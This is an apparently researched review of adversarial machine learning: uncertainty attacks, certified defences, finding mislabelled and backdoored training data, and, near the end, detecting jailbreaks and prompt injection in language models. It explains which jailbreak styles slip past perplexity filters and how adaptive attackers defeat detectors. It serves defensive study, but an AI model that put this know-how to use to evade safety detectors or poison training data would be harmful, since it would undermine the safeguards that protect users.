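Lowering the uncertainty lets a wrong answer pass without review. A fraudster who already has a digit that the network misreads would only need to lower the network's uncertainty about it. Raising the uncertainty makes reviewers waste time on clear inputs. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, give the example of a hospital that orders unnecessary tests because someone has tampered with patients' data. An operator who monitored only the network's accuracy would notice neither attack, because the predicted labels can stay the same.

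### Does robust training protect the signal?

The standard defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which trains the network on the worst changes that an attack can find:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and ℓ for its prediction error. The formula has no term for uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues investigated whether adversarial training protects uncertainty estimates anyway, in a paper whose final version appeared online in *Pattern Recognition* in October 2025.

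Their theoretical argument covers two classes, A and B. Let z be the true probability of A. With enough data, ordinary training leads the network to output z. If an attacker can shift the output by β, the best output under adversarial training is instead

α = z − β(2z − 1)

which is closer to ½. With z = 0.95 and β = 0.2, for example, α is 0.77, and the entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.78 bits. An attacker who wants to lower the entropy to a given value then has further to go. Raising it to the maximum of 1 bit requires reaching the decision boundary, which adversarial training makes harder. The argument assumes that training reaches an ideal equilibrium, and Ledda and colleagues present it as a guide rather than a complete theory.

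The experiments used 15 CIFAR-10 networks and 8 ImageNet networks from RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially trained models. The attacks used 150 steps of PGD to push prediction entropy both up and down on 8,000 test images from each dataset. They could change each pixel by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. An image's uncertainty span is the highest entropy the attack could reach minus the lowest. Entropy is computed with natural logarithms, so the largest possible span for ten classes is 2.30.

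The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 networks. The calibration gap is roughly the accuracy minus the average confidence, so a positive gap means the network is underconfident.

| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy under ordinary attack | Mean uncertainty span | Gap, unaltered images | Gap, uncertainty lowered | Gap, uncertainty raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.335 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
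| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.368 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 89.0% | 63.4% | 0.470 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.821 | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.22 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.920 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

Across the CIFAR-10 networks, the mean span ranged from 0.335 to 0.920, or 15% to 40% of the maximum. This excludes one network with a span of 0.149, which Ledda and colleagues consider unreliable because its design hinders the kind of attack they used. On ImageNet, the range was 1.35 to 2.27, or 20% to 33% of the maximum. Robustness to ordinary attacks only loosely predicted the span. The two WideResNets in the table have almost the same accuracy under attack, but one has about twice the span.

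A small span doesn't by itself make a signal useful. A network that gave every image the same entropy would have a span of zero, but its entropy couldn't be used to tell which images were hard. The ResNet-18 has the smallest reliable span on CIFAR-10 partly because its confidence is low on all images, and far below its accuracy even on unaltered ones. Most of the CIFAR-10 networks are also underconfident, which keeps them from becoming overconfident under attack. On ImageNet, four of the eight networks became overconfident when the attack lowered their uncertainty, with gaps as large as −0.28.

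All 23 networks had adversarial training, so these results can't show how much it helped. The direct comparison comes from image segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. There were 21 classes, which gives a maximum entropy of 3.04. An ordinary network had a mean span of 2.64, so attacks could push its uncertainty to almost any value. An adversarially trained network had a mean span of 0.25. The difference is large, but the networks also had different designs, and there was only one of each.

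Ledda and colleagues also tested whether entropy could still pick out unfamiliar images when an attacker tried to disguise them. They mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 images from classes that the networks had never seen. Before the attack, the AUROC for six robust networks was between 0.82 and 0.84. Changes of up to 8/255 reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of them and to 0.35 for the sixth, which was then usually more confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones. Adversarial training therefore seems to limit how much an attacker can manipulate entropy, but not enough to make it a reliable way to detect unfamiliar images.

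Malinin and Gales trained prior networks to classify attacked images correctly but with more uncertainty than natural ones, so an adaptive attacker has to both change the label and keep the uncertainty low. Attacks still succeeded on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but they took more computation than attacks on networks that used ordinary adversarial training or dropout.

### Guaranteed bounds

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers every change up to a given size, so it holds against adaptive attackers too. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review networks designed to make certificates cheap. In such a network, changing the input by ‖δ‖ changes the vector of raw scores by at most L‖δ‖, where L is a known constant. Let γ be the gap between the top two raw scores. By Kalita and Singh's inequality, no change smaller than

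γ / (√2 L)

can alter the label. The margin, one of the simplest difficulty signals, becomes a guarantee. An operator can use it to reject every image whose guaranteed radius is too small, but this also rejects honest images with small margins.

Other certificates bound the signal itself. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses a certified lower bound c↓ and upper bound c↑ on a model's score over all allowed changes. Suppose the score is a difficulty signal and the operator normally flags images that score above t. Flagging every image with c↑ > t ensures that an attacker can't hide an image that originally scored above t. But this rule flags more non-adversarial images and makes it easier for an attacker to swamp the reviewers. Flagging only images with c↓ > t prevents swamping but makes it easier to hide errors. The operator has to choose between these protections when t lies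 between an image's two bounds.

Certificates can also cover the reliability of a set of confidence estimates. *CalCErt* (2026) bounds how much small changes to an image can shift a medical image classifier's confidence, and uses this bound to limit the miscalibration within each range of confidence, without retraining the model. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) bounds how far attacks can reduce that probability, for all sizes of change at once.

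The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation required. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes provable defences as often impractical for this reason, whereas defences that need less computation come without guarantees. Lipschitz networks need less computation because a single run of the network gives the margin, but the guaranteed radius is useful only if L is small compared with the margins.

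## Can difficulty separate hard, mislabelled and poisoned training examples?

An attacker who can tamper with the training data may not need to get an altered input past a detector later, because the model will already have learned what the attacker wants. Developers often clean a training set by checking its hardest examples first, since wrong labels should be hard to learn. This finds many mislabelled examples, but it also flags unusual examples with correct labels and can miss poisoned examples that are easy to learn.

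A training example comes with a label y, so a developer can measure how far the model's prediction is from that label, usually with the loss ℓ = −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the label. The loss is 0.05 when p_y is 0.95 and 3.00 when p_y is 0.05. Unlike entropy, which needs no label, the loss is high when a confident prediction contradicts the label, but it doesn't show whether the prediction or the label is wrong.

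### Following an example through training

A large network can eventually fit almost every training label, including the wrong ones, so the final loss is of little use for telling examples apart. Most measures therefore follow each example through training. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 after randomising 40% of the labels. Early in training, the networks tended to predict the original, correct classes of the relabelled images, and they learned the random labels only later. An example with a wrong label therefore tends to keep a high loss for longer.

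Many methods for noisy data rely on this delay and trust the examples with the smallest loss. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) recommends averaging each example's loss over all of training and comparing these averages only among examples with the same label. It proves that the correctly labelled examples in each such group have smaller losses if the network is close enough to an ideal one. The proof assumes, roughly, that correct labels outnumber each kind of wrong label, and the method may fail when they don't.

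A cruder measure counts how often the network's classification of an example changes from correct to incorrect during training. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, call each such change a forgetting event. An image classified wrong, right, wrong, right and right, in that order, has one forgetting event. Toneva and colleagues checked each image only when it came up in training, so their counts are lower bounds. Across five training runs, the network never forgot 91.7% of the MNIST images once it had learned them, compared with 31.3% of the CIFAR-10 images. The counts were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.89 between runs.

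Dataset cartography places each example on a map with two coordinates. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, record the probability of the given label after each of E passes through the data (epochs) and compute its mean and standard deviation:

confidence: μ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ(y | x)

variability: σ = √( (1/E) Σₑ (pₑ(y | x) − μ)² )

Suppose a model assigns an example's label probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10 over four epochs. The example has a confidence of 0.05 and a variability of 0.03, so Swayamdipta and colleagues would call it "hard-to-learn". An example with probabilities of 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7 has a confidence of 0.50 and a variability of 0.25, and they would call it "ambiguous". They mean ambiguous to the model, so an expert might still find the right label obvious. Most examples have high confidence and low variability, and they call these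 "easy-to-learn".

Many of the hard-to-learn examples had wrong labels. In one example from WinoGrande, a dataset of fill-in-the-blank sentences, Jason got into deep financial trouble and Joel didn't, but the label gave Joel as the one who managed his money badly.

But hard examples are also valuable. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a language model on different thirds of WinoGrande and tested it on a separately collected set of similar sentences. It scored 87.2% after training on the hardest-to-learn third and 87.6% after training on the most ambiguous third, compared with 85.6% for a random third and 86.0% for the full set. A developer who deleted every hard example to remove wrong labels would probably lose useful examples too.

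Prediction depth uses the layers of the trained network rather than its training history. At each layer, Baldock and colleagues find the 30 training images whose activations are nearest to the input's and take a vote among their labels. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every vote agrees with the network's final answer. For example, if the votes at six successive layers are dog, cat, dog, cat, cat and cat, and the network answers "cat", the depth is 4.

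Images with a small prediction depth were also easier by other measures. The network learned them earlier and classified them more accurately. On the CIFAR-10 test images, depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the margin between the top two raw scores, so the two signals overlap considerably for a new input. Prediction depth is more informative for training data, where a developer can compare an image's depth with and without its label.

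### A wrong label or a rare case?

Suppose a training set contains thousands of ordinary sevens and three barred sevens, all labelled correctly, plus one neat, ordinary seven labelled "1". Halfway through training, the network might give a probability of 0.05 to the assigned label of both a barred seven and the mislabelled seven. Both examples would then have a loss of 3.00, but the developer should correct the label of the mislabelled seven and look for more barred sevens.

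The rest of the data can help to tell a mislabelled example from a hard one. A mislabelled image may resemble thousands of images that have a different label, whereas a hard but correctly labelled image, such as a 7 written with a bar through it, just has few similar images with the same label.

Baldock and colleagues use this difference by measuring an image's depth both when it is in the training set and when it is held out. They trained 250 networks on random 90% portions of CIFAR-10, so each image was held out about 25 times, and averaged the depths. The table shows the four extreme combinations, with the paper's examples from the class "bird".

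| | Small depth in training | Large depth in training |
|---|---|---|
| Small depth when held out | Easy: small garden birds | Looks like a different class: birds flying against a blue background, which resemble aeroplanes |
| Large depth when held out | Ambiguous unless the label is given: ostriches | Ambiguous: unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

When a clear photograph of a cat labelled "dog" is held out of training, the early layers already place it among the cats, so the network settles on an answer at a small depth. When the photograph is in the training set, the network has to learn to answer "dog" and does so only in the last layers, so the depth is large. A rare but correctly labelled bird usually has a large depth in both cases. Comparing the two depths therefore separates many wrong labels from rare cases, which a single loss can't do.

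They don't distinguish a mislabelled image from a misleading image with the right label. The flying birds are correctly labelled, but they fall in the same corner as the mislabelled images. Deleting everything in that corner would also remove the examples from which the network learns that such shapes can be birds.

Baldock and colleagues also found that the network classified only 25% of the 100 images that best fitted the description "ambiguous unless the label is given" correctly, while a vote among neighbours at a middle layer got 98% right. Part of this gain comes from choosing images with a small depth in training, which means that the earlier layers already placed them near others of their own class. An operator can't make the same selection with new, unlabelled images.

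In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) use one half of the data to test the labels in the other. They train a network on the first half until it classifies every example as labelled, then continue training it on the second half only. For each example in the first half, they record the second-split forgetting time, which is the epoch after which the network never again predicts the example's given label.

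The network should soon forget that the neat 7 was labelled "1", because the second half is full of similar sevens with the right label. It should forget the barred sevens more slowly, because little in the second half affects how it classifies them. Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple linear model, in which rare examples have almost nothing in common with the rest of the data. If training on the second half continues indefinitely, the model forgets the rare examples too.

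One experiment tested rarity by grouping the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 larger ones, each made of five subclasses, each with between 32 and 500 images. Images from small subclasses took longer to learn, but subclass size had little to do with how quickly the network forgot them. Another experiment mixed MNIST digits with the more complex CIFAR-10 photographs and mislabelled 10% of each. The network learned many correctly labelled photographs as slowly as mislabelled ones, but forgot the mislabelled ones much sooner.

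The next table gives the AUROCs of several measures for finding wrong labels. In the first four columns of scores, the measures come from training on the first half. The mean probability of the label is essentially the measure called confidence in dataset cartography.

| Dataset | Time of learning | Share of epochs correct | Mean probability of the label | Forgetting events | Second-split forgetting time | Learning and forgetting combined |
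|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (photographs) | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.580 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.300 | 0.865 | 0.926 |
| MNIST | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.965 | 0.377 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.386 | 0.987 | 0.997 |

Maini and colleagues claim that their forgetting time beats the older measures on every dataset, but by these numbers it does so only on Imagenette. The combined ranking is best or joint best on all five datasets.

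The AUROCs also compare wrong labels with all the correct ones, most of which are easy, so they are weak evidence about rare cases. Measuring accuracy after deleting examples is a more relevant test. When Maini and colleagues removed the CIFAR-10 examples the network had learned last, accuracy on new images fell further than when they removed examples at random. When the data contained wrong labels, removing the examples the network forgot first improved accuracy. Even without added noise, removing them reduced accuracy less than random removal did.

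In the table, forgetting events have an AUROC of 0.300, which means that mislabelled examples were usually forgotten less often than correctly labelled ones. In contrast, Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and found that the most forgotten examples were the mislabelled ones. Maini and colleagues suggest that the network often learns a wrong label so late that it has little time left to forget it. The counting method may also matter, because Toneva and colleagues rank examples that the network never learns as if they had been forgotten infinitely often.

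Both teams created their wrong labels at random, which makes the task easier than it often is in practice. If one annotator labelled every barred 7 as a "1", the second half of the data would repeat the first half's mistake and make it look correct. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) warns that methods for handling noise can fail on rare examples, where most of the few available labels may be wrong. It suggests collecting several labels for each such example instead of dropping it.

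*Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) tested whether methods could filter out mislabelled examples while keeping hard, correctly labelled ones. Most did only one well. The best measure was static centroid distance, which uses the position of an example's activations relative to the centre of its class. During training, the activations of hard examples moved closer together, but those of mislabelled examples did not necessarily.

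### Confident learning and errors in test sets

Northcutt and colleagues found their wrong test labels with confident learning, a method from the earlier paper *Confident Learning* (2019). It estimates how many labels are wrong before it decides which ones to flag:

1. Compute the class probabilities for each example with a model that did not train on that example. A common way is to train on three quarters of the data, predict the remaining quarter, and repeat this for each quarter.
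2. For each class j, set a threshold tⱼ equal to the average probability of j among the examples labelled j.
3. If an example labelled i has a probability of at least tⱼ for class j, count it as probably belonging to j. If several classes qualify, choose the most probable one.
4. Use these counts to estimate ρ, the share of labels that are wrong.
5. Rank the n examples by the probability of the given label minus the largest probability of any other class, and flag the ρn lowest.

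The separate thresholds account for a model being more confident about some classes than others. If the average is 0.95 for sevens and 0.80 for ones, an image labelled "1" counts as a probable 7 when the model gives "7" a probability of at least 0.95, while an image labelled "7" counts as a probable 1 when "1" gets at least 0.80. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023), which adapts the method, notes that the probabilities would be overconfident if the model had trained on the same examples.

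Confident learning assumes that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the true class. This accounts for annotators being more likely to label a tiger "cheetah" than "CD player". But they probably also mislabel blurred tigers more often than clear ones, and because confident learning ignores this, it may confuse hard images with mislabelled ones.

For each test set, the table gives the number of flagged labels that people checked, the number they found to be wrong, and the resulting estimate for the whole set.

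| Dataset | Flagged labels checked | Found to be wrong | Estimated share of all labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 (15%) | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 (20%) | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 (26%) | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 2,360 | 458 (19%) | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 (54%) | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 1,870 (75%) | 10.12% |
| 20 Newsgroups (online posts) | 93 | 82 (88%) | 1.09% |
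| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 (55%) | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 1,000 | 732 (73%) | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 275 (90%) | 1.35% |

On average, about half of the flagged labels were wrong. On MNIST, 85 of the 100 flagged labels were correct, so the method mostly found digits that were hard to read. One of the false alarms that Northcutt and colleagues show is probably a badly drawn 5. The estimates in the last column are lower bounds, because nobody checked the labels the algorithm didn't flag.

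### How wrong labels distort a detector's score

Wrong test labels also distort tests of error detectors, because some correct predictions count as errors. Suppose a model misclassifies 200 of 10,000 test images and correctly classifies 300 others that are mislabelled, and all other labels are correct. The test records 500 errors, but 300 of these, or 60%, are correct predictions.

Detector A flags exactly the 200 true errors. Detector B flags 100 of them, plus 200 of the mislabelled images that the model classified correctly.

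| | Recorded true-positive rate | Recorded precision | Actual true-positive rate | Actual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Detector B | 60% | 100% | 50% | 33% |

B scores better than A on the test, although A is perfect. A detector like B is quite plausible, because images that confuse annotators may also produce unusual activations or low confidence even when the model classifies them correctly.

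The AUROC suffers too. Suppose that a signal's true AUROC for errors is a, and that it scores the mislabelled images like any other images that the model got right. A random recorded error is a true error 40% of the time, and otherwise the signal can only guess. The recorded AUROC is therefore

0.4a + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4a + 0.3

A perfect signal would score only 0.70, and one with a true AUROC of 0.90 would score 0.66.

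The share of a network's recorded errors that wrong labels could explain depends on the dataset. Toneva and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a recorded error rate of 3.99%, or about 399 test images, and the 54 labels known to be wrong can account for at most 14% of those. On ImageNet, a network with a recorded error rate of 10% would have 5,000 recorded errors on the validation set, and the 2,916 wrong labels could account for up to 58% of them.

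Wrong labels can also hide real errors. Northcutt and colleagues found that large networks were more likely than small ones to reproduce the wrong labels in ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Such a prediction is scored as correct, so when a detector rightly flags it, the flag is scored as a false alarm. Wrong labels distort tests of attack detectors less, because testers usually know which images they altered, but the labels still affect which attacks count as successful.

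### Poisoned examples that look hard and poisoned examples that look easy

An attacker who changes labels at random produces the same kind of data as the noise experiments in Toneva et al. and Maini et al., so the poisoned examples should look hard, and the same measures should find many of them. But those measures can't show whether an attacker or a careless annotator labelled a clear 7 as "1". An attacker might also relabel only scrawled sevens that could reasonably be read as ones.

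In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training examples and labels them with a chosen answer. For example, an attacker might add a small dot to the corner of many images of digits and label them all "1". The trained network still reads ordinary digits correctly, but it answers "1" for any digit to which the attacker adds the dot.

Backdoor examples often look easy. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested nine attacks, each poisoning 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images. For all nine, the average loss fell faster on the backdoor examples than on the clean ones, and for six, the backdoor loss was almost zero after two epochs. A fixed trigger always predicts the same label, so it is easier to learn than the many features needed to recognise a cat. The attacks that the network learned fastest were generally the most successful.

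Deleting the examples with the highest loss would then increase the poisoned share of the dataset. If 5,000 of 50,000 examples are poisoned and a developer deletes 5,000 hard but clean ones, the poisoned share rises from 10% to about 11%.

Deleting the examples with the lowest loss also works poorly. Li, Koren and colleagues trained models in the ordinary way for 20 epochs on three datasets that contained a simple backdoor, then took the 1% of examples with the lowest loss from each. Backdoor examples made up 26% of those selected from CIFAR-10, 21% from a subset of ImageNet and 89% from a set of traffic-sign photographs, compared with the 10% expected from a random selection. By that stage, many clean examples also had a very low loss.

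They therefore changed the loss for the first part of training to

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, with γ = 0.5

Training lowers an example's loss as usual while it is above 0.5, but flips the sign of the loss when it falls below 0.5, which pushes it back up. This keeps most clean examples near 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.61 for the label, while the network learns the backdoor examples so quickly that their loss falls well below 0.5. With this change, the 1% of examples with the lowest loss were all backdoor examples in each of the three datasets.

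The second part of the method trains the network to raise its loss on the isolated 1% while it continues to learn the rest. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, and accuracy on ordinary images did not fall. This worked even though about nine tenths of the poisoned examples remained in the training set. When the data contained no poison, treating the isolated examples as poison lowered accuracy only from 89.1% to 88.4%.

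The method was weaker against some attacks. An attack that blends another picture into the whole image still succeeded 16% of the time, and one that combines features of existing images succeeded 30% of the time. Li, Koren and colleagues suspect that blended triggers are harder to isolate because they resemble patterns in clean photographs. They also acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to the method might design backdoor examples that keep a high loss, although they knew of no way to do this without controlling the training.

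### When is a pattern a backdoor?

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that backdoors can't be distinguished from natural features of the data without further assumptions. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and kept the correct labels. A network trained on these images became more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. The hat worked as a backdoor trigger, although a natural dataset could also contain a few cats in hats.

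An attacker may not need to change the training data, because patterns that nobody planted can also work as triggers. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph could make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". They cite earlier work in which deer antlers had the same effect for "deer" on CIFAR-10.

Every defence therefore has to assume something about backdoors or clean data, and an attacker can try to violate that assumption. Some defences expect poisoned examples to have unusual activations, and others expect the trigger to be small. Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on held-out examples with a certain feature, when exactly k training examples have that feature. They use the margin of the given label as the output. The strength of the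 feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the benefit of one more example. For a backdoor to work, g must be low when no training example has the trigger and high when all the poisoned examples are present. It must therefore rise steeply somewhere in between.

This also explains why poisoned examples can look either hard or easy. Suppose a training image shows a 7 with a dot in the corner and is labelled "1". If no other image has the dot, this is a mislabelled 7, and its label is hard to learn. The label becomes easy to learn when 500 images have both the dot and the label "1", because the model can learn to associate the two.

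To estimate the strengths, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks on each of eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, giving each network a random subset of the data. They searched for groups of examples that strongly reinforced one another's labels. The resulting scores separated poisoned from clean examples with AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.96. In one version, the attacker had added a trigger to 1.5% of the images and changed their labels. A network trained on this version correctly classified only 19.9% of test images containing the trigger. After they removed the 10% of training examples with the highest scores and retrained the network, it correctly classified 85.1%.

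Most of the removed examples must have been harmless. If 1.5% of the data is poisoned and the developer removes 10%, at most 15% of the removed examples can be poisoned. The removal reduced accuracy on ordinary images modestly, by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points across the eight versions.

The assumption can also fail when an attacker plants many examples. In one version with 5% of the data poisoned, a random half of the data already contained so many triggers that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on smaller random subsets solved the problem, but a developer who doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned may not know which subset size to use.

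Rare natural cases could again cause false alarms. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because adding a few photographs of the breed quickly improves the network's accuracy on it. Their method assumes that the trigger is stronger than any natural feature with the same number of examples.

Language models face similar attacks during instruction tuning, which trains a model on pairs of instructions and desired responses. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes this stage as vulnerable to poisoning, especially when the pairs come from human annotators or open-source collections. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) is about auditing instruction-tuned models for poisoning at the level of whole tasks.

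Loss is harder to interpret for these data than for images with a single label. The usual loss for a response of T tokens is the average

ℓ = −(1/T) Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the instruction. A correct answer can have a high loss because many other wordings would have been equally good. A fixed phrase that an attacker has tied to a trigger may soon have a very low loss, but so may a harmless stock phrase that appears in thousands of responses. The text experiments of Swayamdipta and colleagues and Maini and colleagues used tasks with a fixed set of answers, so they don't establish how well difficulty would separate poisoned responses from these harmless ones.

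## Do difficulty signals find malicious prompts to language models?

Even if a language model was trained on clean data, attackers can write prompts that make it do something its developer or user doesn't want. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the model's safety training should prevent, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in a document, email or web page, and the model follows it instead of doing the user's task.

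The attacker who altered the 7 wanted a wrong answer, but someone who jailbreaks a language model usually wants a correct one, because faulty instructions are useless to them. The model's mistake is to answer at all. There is therefore no obvious reason to expect a jailbreak to raise a signal that estimates the chance of a wrong answer, such as a probe of the activations. A forbidden question may be easy for the model if the answer is common in its training data, while an honest question about an open problem in geometry is very hard.

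Benign prompts can also be strange or difficult. People paste in source code and error logs, write in languages that are rare in the training data, and ask math questions that the model will probably get wrong. A detector based on difficulty or strangeness could flag many of these prompts.

A difficulty signal could still work if the attack itself makes the model less confident than a harmless prompt would. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) expect this of both types in an existing classification of jailbreaks. Attacks with competing objectives put the model's training to follow instructions in conflict with its training to refuse, for example through role play. Attacks with mismatched generalisation use text in a form that the model can read but its safety training hardly covered, such as a cipher.

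### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If a reference model gives the t-th token of a prompt the probability P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the perplexity of a prompt with n tokens is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σₜ ln P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

A text whose tokens each have a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. A perplexity filter flags any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold.

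Perplexity is well suited to detecting one kind of attack. Some programs search for a string of tokens that makes the model comply when the string is added to the end of a harmful request. These strings usually look like gibberish. In a 2023 test by Alon and Kamfonas, nearly 90% of the strings from one such program had a perplexity above 1,000. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) cite this result in *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit of six defences against jailbreaks.

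Averaging over a long prompt can hide a short string of improbable tokens. If the string's 20 tokens have a probability of 1/1,000 each and the other 80 tokens in the prompt have a probability of 1/10 each, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only 25. Some filters therefore compute perplexity over a sliding window of, say, ten tokens. A window inside the string would have a perplexity of 1,000.

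People write many jailbreaks by hand as stories, role plays or hypothetical questions. These prompts contain no gibberish, and each word follows naturally from the last. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They ran a windowed perplexity filter at five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of them, although 346 were successful attacks according to an automated judge whose labels people partly checked.

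The 3,000 records are weaker evidence than 3,000 independent tests would be, because they all come from the same 100 prompts and a filter that flags nothing at its lowest threshold can't flag anything at a higher one. The success rates also varied for reasons unrelated to the filter. Phi-4, one of the six models, complied with 24% of the prompts without a defence and in 11% of the records with the filter, although the filter had blocked nothing. Still, the filter would very probably catch fewer than 4% of fluent jailbreaks if the 100 prompts were a random sample of them. Alon and Kamfonas had already warned that their method fails on prompts that people write by hand.

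Perplexity can even be lower for attacks than for harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues tested it on six models. For AutoDAN, a program that evolves readable jailbreaks by mutating and recombining them, the AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.82. For handwritten attacks with competing objectives, it was about 0.5. For an attack that uses a cipher, it was between 0.01 and 0.03, which means the attacks almost always scored lower than the harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the attack's fixed format and examples. As with the attacked photographs of cats and dogs, an operator could flag low values instead of high ones, but the filter would then miss the gibberish attacks.

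Real users' prompts also tend to be more surprising than the tidy ones that developers use to set thresholds. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, to set perplexity thresholds that should flag 5% of harmless prompts. The same thresholds flagged between 12% and 17% of harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts that real people had sent to a chatbot.

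### Confidence in the first token

The probability of the most likely first token in a language model's response is the counterpart of an image classifier's top probability, and the model already computes it when generating the response. If a jailbreak makes both an answer and a refusal likely, the probability may be split between a token that begins an answer and one that begins a refusal.

Chen and colleagues found that this happens on some models but not on others. The table gives AUROCs for two 13-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, treating low confidence as the sign of an attack. The last two columns give results for the researchers' full method, which adds an instruction to the prompt.

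| Attack | Perplexity, Llama 2 | Perplexity, Vicuna | First token, Llama 2 | First token, Vicuna | Full method, Llama 2 | Full method, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Handwritten, competing objectives | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Cipher | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Handwritten, mismatched generalisation | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

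On Vicuna, a random AutoDAN prompt produced a more confident first token than a random harmless prompt 95% of the time. This is probably because AutoDAN searches for prompts that maximize the probability of a chosen harmful answer. A successful search raises the probability of that answer's first token, just as a long search on an image raises the probability of the wrong class.

The full method makes two changes. The first-token columns already include one of them, temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a number τ before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. This can change how prompts rank by confidence. In Chen and colleagues' example, two prompts have raw scores of (10, 9, 1) and (10, 8, 8). Their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79 with τ = 1, but 0.62 and 0.58 with τ = 2, which reverses the order. Scaling lowers confidence most when many alternatives have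 similar scores, which Chen and colleagues say is typical of jailbreaks.

The other change is to add a short instruction before the prompt, such as one telling the model that it is a good assistant. This raises the model's confidence on harmless prompts more than on jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues think the instruction has little influence on jailbreaks because the jailbreak text dominates the model's computation.

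Across six models and four kinds of attack, the full method had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.99. It added 2 seconds to a test run that took 394 seconds without it. A version with a learned instruction did better, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 on AutoDAN and 0.88 to 0.99 on the cipher attack, which was not in its training data.

These results are strong, but the test conditions were favourable. The six models date from 2023, the tests had as many jailbreaks as harmless prompts, and Chen and colleagues used training data to choose the temperature. An adaptive attacker with full access to the model and the detector reduced the AUROC on a smaller version of Vicuna to 0.48. Attacks prepared in the same way on other models were easy to detect, with AUROCs of about 0.9, so Chen and colleagues suggest keeping the method secret.

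### Entropy from one token to the next

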